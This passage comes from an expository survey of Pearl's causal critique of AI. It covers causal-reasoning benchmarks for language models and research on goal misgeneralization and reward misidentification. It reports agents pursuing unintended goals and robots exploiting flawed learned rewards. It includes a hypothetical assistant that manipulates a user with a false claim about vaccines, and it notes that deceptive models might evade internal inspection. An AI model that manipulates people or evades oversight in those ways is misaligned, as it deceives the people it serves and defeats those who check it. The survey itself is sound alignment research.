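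Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The exception is an agent whose goals all concern the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the probabilities cannot be estimated from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. In the 2024 theorem, a single decision is enough because the known probability q provides a scale for measuring the agent's preferences. The short-sighted agent acts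 in one fixed environment, which provides no such scale.

This result partly answers Pearl's second reason. An agent that knows where each action leads from each state can work out the effect of any sequence of actions, including sequences it has never tried. But doing two things at once counts as a separate action in this setting, and the agent needs to know that action's effects too. The theorem also assumes that nothing is hidden, which rules out the confounders that make causal inference difficult.

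A world model of this kind also contains less causal information than a causal graph. If two features of the environment always change together, the model can predict both without showing which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Having a model and being able to use it

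Both theorems show that someone could work out a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent can use it. A program could look up its decisions in a table that lists the best decision after every possible change. It would have no regret, so the 2024 theorem would apply, and a mathematician could recover the whole causal graph from the table. But if the painkiller turned out to have a dangerous side effect, the table would be useless, because it was drawn up for the old payoffs. Someone with the causal graph and its probabilities could calculate the best decisions for the new payoffs.

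A real network is unlikely to be a table like this, because there are far too many possible changes to store one by one. But it could still fall well short of a model that the agent can apply to any question. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with one. Pearl made a similar distinction in 2021 with his example of a sound wave and its spectrum. Even an agent that can use an accurate model may pursue a goal that nobody intended.

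Pearl was right that an agent needs a causal model to cope with every change, at least under the conditions of the 2024 theorem. But these results undermine the other half of the remedy claim, because nobody has to write the model. Dasgupta and colleagues gave their agents no graph and no rules for causal reasoning, and the agents still learned to experiment and use the results. The information came from interventions and from training on systems that resembled those in the test.

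There is still a good case for giving an agent causal knowledge explicitly when it can't experiment freely. Deng and colleagues survey methods that do this, partly because ordinary agents need so much trial and error. A medical program can't try thousands of treatments on patients, and the records it learns from may leave out things that influenced the doctors' decisions, such as a patient's income. It then has to rely on people's assumptions about what was left out, and if those are wrong, its estimates of the treatments' effects may be wrong too.

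## Do language models reason about causes or repeat what people wrote?

In September 2023, Pearl told Mackenzie that he'd had to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for data in the form of text. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, and people often write about causes. Pearl said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore", because text may contain information from the second and third levels.

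Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a question from *The Book of Why*. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? ChatGPT first told him that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it replied that the second rifleman would still have fired, so the prisoner would still be dead, and Pearl gave it an A+. But he thought it had no causal model of its own. Someone with a problem about inoculations that had the same causal structure would have to start prompting from scratch.

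By July 2026, Pearl was saying that the limit holds after all. In The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that language models summarise what doctors have already concluded about patients who smoke and patients who don't, rather than looking at the patients themselves. He described the models' input as "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me" and said that how they summarise it is a mystery.

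The later account is more accurate. The causal hierarchy theorem is about data that record only what happened. ChatGPT was never a counterexample, because it also learns from sentences that state causal claims, such as "aspirin relieves headaches." Pearl's description of deep learning did have to change, because although a language model still fits a curve, the text it fits includes the results of experiments and people's conclusions from them.

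Pearl also used to argue that causal understanding is too hard to fake. The number of possible causal questions grows so quickly with the number of variables that no machine could store all the answers, so a machine that answered correctly would need a causal model. He now thinks language models can get around this by taking the answers from what people have written. But his old argument still applies to questions that nobody has answered in writing.

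He proposed testing whether a system could work as an automated scientist if it were given raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and allowed to run some experiments. He thinks today's language models can't do this "without access to the Internet articles". Nobody can run the test quite as he describes it, because a language model that had never seen any text could not read the instructions. Human scientists have also read a great deal before they run their first experiment. Researchers can instead ask models about things that no article describes.

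### Causal parrots

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues made the best-known early case for language models in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which was the cause. It was right 97% of the time. Earlier methods worked from measurements of the two variables, and the best of them scored 13 points lower. GPT-4 also scored 92% on counterfactual questions about everyday situations and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short stories.

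Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that large language models talk about causality but are not causal. Many texts say that it gets colder as one climbs, so a model can give the right answer about altitude by learning correlations between words, because those words happen to state a causal fact.

The two positions are compatible. A model that can identify the direction of most familiar causal relationships would be useful to someone who needs a causal graph before estimating an effect. A high score on familiar pairs is good evidence that a model can do this, but not that it could find a cause nobody had written about. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance fell sharply on causal questions newer than the training data, as one would expect if the models had been repeating their training data.

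Language models can also do something between reasoning about causes and repeating what people wrote. *DMCD* (2026) describes a program in which a language model proposes a causal graph from descriptions of the variables. The researchers worried that the model might be remembering the published graph of a well-known chemical process. When they gave it only neutral names such as X1 and X2, it could no longer produce a graph close to the published one. They then kept the neutral names but supplied heavily reworded descriptions and removed the name of the dataset. The results suggested that the model was working from what the descriptions meant. A model told that X1 is a valve and X2 is the flow through a pipe can draw the arrow without having seen that plant's graph, because it can rely on what people wrote about valves, as an engineer would.

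A test of causal reasoning therefore has to prevent the model from repeating a memorized answer, and preferably from using facts about the subject too. It is much harder to prevent a model from using methods described in its training data.

### Questions that contain their own facts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tries to test reasoning separately from knowledge by putting everything the model needs into the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls this a closed environment, in which the question states the causal graph and the numbers. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program picks a graph of yes-or-no variables and a question from one of the three levels of the hierarchy, calculates the answer, and uses a template to turn it all into English.

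A CLadder question based on the hospital example would read roughly like this. Severity affects treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Among patients with severe cases, 20% recover without treatment and 40% with it. Among patients with mild cases, the figures are 70% and 90%. Half of all cases are severe. Will treatment increase the chance of recovery? The adjustment formula gives a 65% chance of recovery with treatment and 45% without it, so the answer is yes. Jin's group also replaced the usual nouns with nonsense words in some versions, so that medical knowledge would not help.

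In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and gave them to a series of models. Guessing would score about 50%. "With reasoning" means the model could work through the problem at length before answering.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
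| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

The 2023 scores are clearly out of date, but Clarke and colleagues doubt that the new ones show causal reasoning. On many of the questions about average effects, comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease nearly always gives the right answer. This works in the hospital question above, where the first two percentages are 20% and 40%. The researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as the question's length and its first few numbers. It scored 87%, better than GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning.

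Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored well above chance when all the probabilities were removed. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that CLadder questions have spread across the internet since 2023 and that the models learned their patterns in training.

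This evidence is enough to reject CLadder as proof of causal reasoning, but it does not prove that the models can't reason. Nobody outside the companies knows whether CLadder was in the training data. Prior exposure to CLadder also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 gained 15 points when it could reason at length, since its training data was the same either way. And a good reasoner could sometimes answer without using the numbers. For example, if treatment and recovery are linked only by a common effect, the graph alone shows that treatment does not affect recovery.

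Clarke and colleagues then tried the models on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual puzzles with invented names. In one puzzle of this kind, X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and the model must say whether Y would occur without X. Every GPT model scored between 48% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. But the random forest that had been trained on CLadder scored 79% without reasoning about counterfactuals at all. CounterBench must therefore contain surface patterns of its own, which makes the GPT models' low scores weaker evidence that they can't reason about causes.

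The researchers' request for one-word answers also mattered. In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) had found that some models, when asked plainly, gave the same answer to nearly every question, which guarantees a score of about 50%. Instructions to extract the causal graph and work through it raised GPT-4o's score from 53% to 76%. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached about 90% with a more elaborate procedure that included checking and backtracking.

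### From correlation to cause

CLadder provides the causal graph, while Corr2Cause provides a list of correlations and tests what a model can conclude about the graph from them. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), by the makers of Corr2Cause, describes it as the first dataset to test pure causal reasoning in language models, with more than 200,000 items.

In the garden sprinkler example, rain and the sprinkler are each related to wet grass but not to each other. A Corr2Cause item would call rain A, the sprinkler B and wet grass C, and ask whether A directly causes C. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. This one does, if these are the only variables and we assume faithfulness. Suppose instead that all three are related, but A and C become unrelated once we know B. Then "A causes B" is not valid, because a chain from C through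 B to A fits just as well.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) compared old and new models on this test. Most of the claims are invalid, so the researchers used the F1 score, which rises when a model finds valid claims and falls when it labels invalid ones as valid. Random guessing scores 20 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 66. When the researchers split the task into four prompts, one for each stage of a standard causal discovery algorithm, o3-mini scored 84.

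Part of this progress came from the researchers, since even the prompt that produced the score of 66 laid out the steps of the algorithm. The experiment shows that o3-mini could follow a method for inferring causes from correlations, but not whether it would have chosen that method itself. Following the method is still more than matching patterns, as a comparison with older models shows. One trained on Corr2Cause items scored 95 on new items of the same kind, but only 55 on paraphrased versions.

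A model that does well on Corr2Cause has not overcome the limit on what observational data can show about causes. Each item states the correlations exactly, so the model does not have to estimate them from raw data. The answer then follows from those correlations and the assumption of faithfulness, whether a model or a person is answering.

### Choosing the experiments

Pearl's test requires a system to collect evidence as well as interpret it. The simplest version uses a blicket detector, a machine that switches on when someone puts the right objects on it, which psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models four objects, two of which could work the machine. Depending on the rule, the machine switched on with either of those two objects or only with both together.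 The participants chose their own tests and decided when to stop.

With the easier rule, 48 of 51 adults worked out both the rule and the objects, and GPT-5 did so in all 24 of its trials. With the harder rule, 34 of 51 adults (67%) succeeded, as did GPT-5 in 22 of 24 trials (92%). The other models did much worse on the harder rule, ranging from 15 successes for GPT-5 mini to one for a DeepSeek chat model.

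Samiei and colleagues stress that language models often explore less efficiently than people and that the best adults did better than any model. But they chose those adults for making no mistakes. In successful trials with the harder rule, GPT-5 averaged slightly fewer tests than the adults, 10.4 against 11.2. A larger problem is the small size of the task. Four objects allow only 16 combinations, and the machine always responds the same way to a given combination, so anyone who tries them all will have the answer.

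*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used noisier and larger systems. For each trial, a program invents a new causal mechanism linking the properties of an imaginary crystal, so no article can contain the answer. The model sees some earlier measurements and may experiment by changing some of the crystal's properties. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal and state the causal graph. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but scored only 0.47 out of 1 on the graph. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its graph score rose to 0.80.

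This is what we would expect from Pearl's hierarchy. Predicting one property of a new crystal from its other properties depends largely on association, and recorded measurements are good for that. But they leave many causal arrows undetermined, which experiments help to settle. The agents also stopped too soon, typically leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused. The failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted data the agent had already collected.

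The most demanding test of this kind appeared in November 2026. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables named with random strings. Each agent had a fixed budget for observations and experiments, and an experiment used more of it than an observation. To succeed, the agent had to rule out indirect causes. Suppose diet affects blood pressure only through sodium. An experiment that changes diet without controlling sodium will show an effect on blood pressure. The effect disappears if the experimenter holds sodium fixed, which shows that diet is an indirect cause.

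GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right set of direct causes in every trial on the main set of problems. Most of the other models rarely or never ran an experiment that held the other variables fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only how large the effects were. But when it was given results from such experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 trials, compared with 9 of 15 when the results came from experiments without that control. Across all the models, Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of the errors to a failure to collect the right evidence.

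A budget 125 times larger raised an agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but only because the agent tested more candidates. It still hardly ever held the other variables fixed. A written five-step procedure worked better, getting three models that had never run a controlled experiment to run several per trial. Their success rates were still only 87%, 73% and 40%.

Standard statistical methods are still a useful baseline. Liu and colleagues wrote a simple program that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each and applies a textbook significance test. It succeeded in 299 of 300 trials on the same budget, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record is about what a competent user of standard methods would achieve. Older models do worse than such methods. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) scored a conventional algorithm at 43 out of 100 for recovering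 causal graphs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32 and GPT-5.4 at 23. A random graph scored 24. They warn that their benchmark still needs calibrating.

GPT-6 Astra has therefore passed a small version of Pearl's test. It worked from raw numbers, chose its own experiments, and dealt with variables nobody has written about. However, the researchers had chosen the variables and there were no hidden common causes, so the test left out two of the hardest parts of real science.

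GPT-6 Astra had certainly read about controlled experiments, so a sceptic could say that it was reciting the method. But Pearl wants people to give machines the tools of causal inference, such as the do-calculus, and never asked machines to invent them. A model that learned these tools from textbooks has what he would have programmed into it. The objection does count against citing GPT-6 Astra as proof that a network could have discovered the method itself. The agents of Dasgupta and colleagues are better evidence for that, because they had never read anything and still learned to experiment on systems of five variables.

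### Worlds in which the textbooks are wrong

Researchers can also rule out recitation by testing models on altered scientific laws. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, took 118 problems from published research and changed a formula in each, for example by adding a term. They built a simulator based on the altered formula. A model could choose inputs, see the outputs, and try to work out the law.

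The researchers first checked which of the original formulas each of their fourteen models could write down from memory, given only a description of the variables. Every model could write down the same 11 formulas, and no model could write down any of another 46. The models recovered at least the published part of the law 92% of the time in the first group and 61% of the time in the second. But they recovered the complete altered law only about 12% or 13% of the time, whether or not they could recall the original.

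So remembering a published law helped the models reproduce it, but made little difference to whether they found the part that was new. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law for how much light a substance absorbs, all fourteen models recovered the published law and none found what the researchers had added. GPT-6 did much better than average, finding 42% of the altered laws overall and 39% of those whose originals no model could recall. It must have worked out the latter from its experiments, but each problem specified which variables were the inputs and which was the output, so it never had to find the direction of causation.

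In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models less help. They put twelve models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them to explore, without mentioning that anything was unusual. Each of the 14 scenes had one altered physical law. In one scene, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, while the other eleven models never did.

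Some of GPT-6 Astra's experiments were well chosen. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball each changed colour when they collided. They might have exchanged colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Both would have turned blue if balls flip, but both stayed red, as they would if balls exchange colours. GPT-6 Astra could not have found that result in a physics textbook, and a scientist would use the same reasoning to choose between two causal explanations.

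It usually failed because it stopped early. It used about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference. Nearly all its reports stuck to what its experiments supported, but only 19% gave the altered law correctly and in full. Other models missed the clue. In another scene, Gemini 3.7 Flash noted that a red ball had started to move by itself, but continued with the experiments it had already planned. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a hint about each scene, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

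Familiar physics may make this harder, because a model trained on thousands of accounts of ordinary falling objects will tend to predict the usual outcome unless it detects that those accounts no longer apply. The results therefore fit Pearl's complaint that language models depend on what people have written, at least for eleven of the twelve, but they also show that the dependence is not total.

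### Data from real research

Real research, unlike a simulated world, has no known correct answer to check against. For each of their 118 problems, Huang and colleagues also gave the models the existing scientific data and asked for a formula that would predict held-out data better than the best published one. On a scale where the best published formula scores 50 and a perfect predictor scores 100, GPT-6 averaged 51 and the other models averaged between 21 and 50.

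GPT-6 clearly beat the published formula on 59% of the problems whose formula no model could recall, but on only 36% of those whose formula every model could recall. It can't have found the better formulas by repeating the published ones. Familiar formulas may be harder to improve on, so the difference doesn't show that recalling a formula makes it harder for the model to find a better one.

A formula can fit data well without describing what causes what. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Predicting held-out data is mostly a question of association, and Pearl already thinks language models are useful at that level. The models also couldn't run experiments on these problems, and people had already chosen the variables and cleaned the data.

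Pearl doesn't rule out that experiments could supply what language models are missing. The host of The Peterman Pod asked him about a fleet of robots that run experiments, feed the results to a language model and repeat this until they discover something. Pearl answered "Sure", but said he also needed to know how people do it.

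## Does the critique explain why trained agents pursue the wrong goal?

An agent can learn by acting, keep its skills in a new setting and still use them to pursue the wrong goal. Pearl's critique explains part of this. Training data often fit more than one goal, and only a change that makes those goals call for different actions can show which one the developers meant. But the critique doesn't explain which goal the agent will learn, and an agent with a perfect causal model of its surroundings could still pursue the wrong one.

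### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

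The agent picked up many coins anyway, because they often lay in its path. When the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent scored almost the same, so it can't have been steering towards the coin.

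This failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one intended in training. "Goal" here means only what the agent's behaviour tends to achieve, and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

An agent that fell into the first pit would have lost its skills instead. Langosco and colleagues showed how to tell the two failures apart, using artificial paths through a grid. They calculated how likely each path was for an agent heading towards a goal and for one that only reacts to what is in front of it. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for paths to the goal's former location, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

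A badly specified reward is a different problem. If developers reward the wrong thing, an agent can behave badly and still earn a high reward. The CoinRun agent was trained with a correct reward, given only for collecting coins, and did badly by that same measure. Bengio and his colleagues point out that both problems can occur in one system.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and raising that share helped more. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

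### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order without being told the order. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner often led the agent through the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The researchers then introduced a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner despite the penalties, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

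When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, the agent got stuck. This loss of skill hurt the agent much less than following a bad guide did.

Their language-model case used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asked for each value and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the researchers asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. The ten samples fitted both the intended goal of asking for whatever is missing and the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

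### Why training can't choose between the goals

The causal explanation of these failures is easiest to see in CoinRun. Let C be 1 if the agent gets the coin and E be 1 if it reaches the end of the level.

1. The game computes the reward as R := 10C, so reaching the end has no effect on it.
2. In training, C and E are always equal. The rule R := 10E therefore gives the right reward on every level too.
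3. More levels of the same kind can't help, because both rules will fit them as well. The rules are like the pairs of models that agree on the data and disagree about interventions.
4. Moving the coin leaves the end of the level where it was. An agent that runs past the coin to the end now has E = 1 and C = 0, and its reward of zero contradicts the second rule.

In principle, one such level is enough to reject the wrong rule. But training only pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward on average, so a wrong goal can survive if it rarely reduces the reward. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could collect shields that destroyed the monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept prioritising shields over apples after the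 monsters had gone. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so the data did distinguish the two goals, but an agent that preferred shields still did well in the short episodes.

The causal argument shows that the training data don't determine the agent's goal, but it doesn't predict which goal the agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that give more frequent feedback. They trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more to its choice than shape. The training reward didn't favour either feature, and it isn't obvious which one the developers should have wanted.

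Researchers can also use interventions to find out what an agent has learned. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

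### Copying a driver

Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing applies most directly to agents that learn by copying an expert. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light turns on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake even for a pedestrian in the road. A network trained without the dashboard in view drives better, although it has less information.

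The first network treats the light as a cause of braking, when it is an effect. Switching the light on by hand would reveal the error, because a human driver wouldn't brake in response.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in five tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra number was better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out recordings, but it scored lower when it played the game. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in a realistic video game. The network that received a record of the car's recent positions predicted the expert's driving better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the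 network without that record.

Their remedy was to train a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then test different subsets to see which earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the tests were simplified, because the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. Its own method needs no trial runs, but it assumes that the previous action is the misleading input. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked while performing the task. All three remedies add something to the recordings of what the expert saw and did, as we would expect from the limit claim.

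A car that doesn't brake for pedestrians has lost a skill, which is different from competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that causal confusion can lead to either failure.

### Learning what people prefer

Developers often can't write down a reward, so they train a network to predict which of two behaviours people will prefer. The agent then learns to maximise that network's score. In the usual method, the probability that someone prefers behaviour B to behaviour A is

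P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the learned reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this method on three simulated robots, with 52,326 comparisons for each. They generated the comparisons from a known reward, so they could train other agents directly on that reward and compare the results.

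| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding examples, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The network learned a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved forward, so the robot could get more reward by carrying the food past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast, because high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the examples. Its learned reward averaged 45.0 for this behaviour and 3.4 for an agent trained on the true reward. Good scores on held-out comparisons didn't reveal these problems, because the robots ended up in situations that the comparisons didn't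 cover as they searched for more reward.

These robots earned plenty of the reward they were trained on, so the fault lay in that reward. Tien and colleagues also distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is available throughout training.

Their results also show that knowing which variables are causes isn't enough. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the network had learned the wrong mechanism for an input that does affect the true reward, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

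### What a causal model would not fix

The CoinRun agent learned by acting, so its data included the results of interventions. Huszár thought such learners might sidestep causal questions, but this agent controlled only its own movements. It couldn't move the coin, and its movements never separated the coin from the end of the level, so the results of its actions didn't settle causal questions about the coin.

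A missing world model doesn't explain the failure either, since the agent could still dodge enemies and cross unfamiliar levels. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. A better model of the environment could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt's theorem, that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model, doesn't rule this out. It defines robustness relative to a given payoff, so an agent could be perfectly robust at reaching the ends of levels even though that is the wrong goal.

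A defender of the critique could correctly reply that the CoinRun agent had not learned that coins, rather than the ends of levels, cause the reward. But an agent could learn this and still run to the end. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life and has always booked restaurants for her. When a pandemic begins, the assistant has enough information to predict that she would prefer a video call, but it books a restaurant anyway and persuades her to go by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

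The assistant in this story has an accurate model of Alice and uses it to manipulate her. Even complete causal knowledge, at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, would not settle which outcome is worth bringing about.

### Searching for the revealing levels

Varied training works in CoinRun because moving the coin is an intervention that separates the two goals, but somebody has to think of moving it. Shah and colleagues note that training always leaves many things fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that developers can't anticipate all of them.

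One proposal is to hide misleading inputs from the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that receives only the features its designers consider causally relevant, so it can't exploit the others. As with recolouring pictures, the designers have to know which features are misleading. Hiding a feature can also make the task harder, since a CoinRun agent that couldn't see walls would have trouble playing.

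*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) describes a program that trains a causal model on the agent's experience, designs an intervention to produce data that would expose any spurious links, and then repeats the process. The model uses features that the researchers defined rather than raw observations.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem without a causal model. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the levels and the maximum reward per level is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average reward. Training that gets only to within 0.01 of that average may therefore produce this mouse. They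 prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

In their alternative, a second program searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. Regret is how far the agent's result falls short of the best possible one. A mouse that always went to the corner would soon face many levels with the cheese elsewhere. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward will be within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels.

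In the experiments, the share of levels that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% to succeed in two of the three games and about 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some needed less. The strongest version did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, but it calculated the best possible result for each level exactly, which is rarely possible outside such simple games.

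One of the methods did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests when it used a more realistic estimate of regret. The agent seldom reached a high score by chance, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The methods also failed if the generator never produced a level that separated the goals, unless they could create one by editing other levels.

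This approach counts against the claim that people must add causal models explicitly, since the program can find the right intervention without a causal graph. But as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, it requires that the agent can be trained in the unusual levels and that the reward is correct there. In a game, it is easy to reward the agent for reaching the cheese wherever it is. In less artificial settings, a reward is especially likely to be wrong in rare situations, and correcting it means deciding what the agent ought to do.

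Other methods try to settle the goal later. The agent in *CoinRun* kept learning on the test levels without rewards, and in at least one case it went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep track of every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals conflict. They warn that the system might be too cautious if it acted only when none of the goals conflicted.

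### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

An observer who watches an agent in training faces the same problem as the agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much the observer can predict if the agent has an internal causal model and always chooses the best action according to that model. They assume the model is accurate about the effects of the agent's decisions in training.

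In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Their figures imply that patients do well 60% of the time with treatment 1 and 40% of the time with treatment 0. The system will now advise patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. Under one internal model that fits the training data perfectly, 80% of these patients will do well with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. Under another, the figures are 40% and 80%, so the system would choose treatment 0 instead. Across all the models that fit, the advantage of treatment 1 ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points. We therefore couldn't learn which treatment the system will choose by watching it in training, however long we watched.

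Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of decisions it might make. However, if the agent learns that a mechanism has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

These figures assume that the agent aims at the outcome we measure. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has developed its own standard of health. Suppose at least 90% of patients who are well by our measure are also well by the agent's. By the agent's standard, the advantage of treatment 1 can then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, it can be anywhere from −100 to +100. An agent that appears to share our goal in training may therefore be unpredictable elsewhere.

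The limit applies to what we can infer from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues suggest also examining a network's internal computations, which might show whether it produces good results for the right reasons. However, a deceptive model might learn to evade those methods too.

### Do language models fit the explanation?

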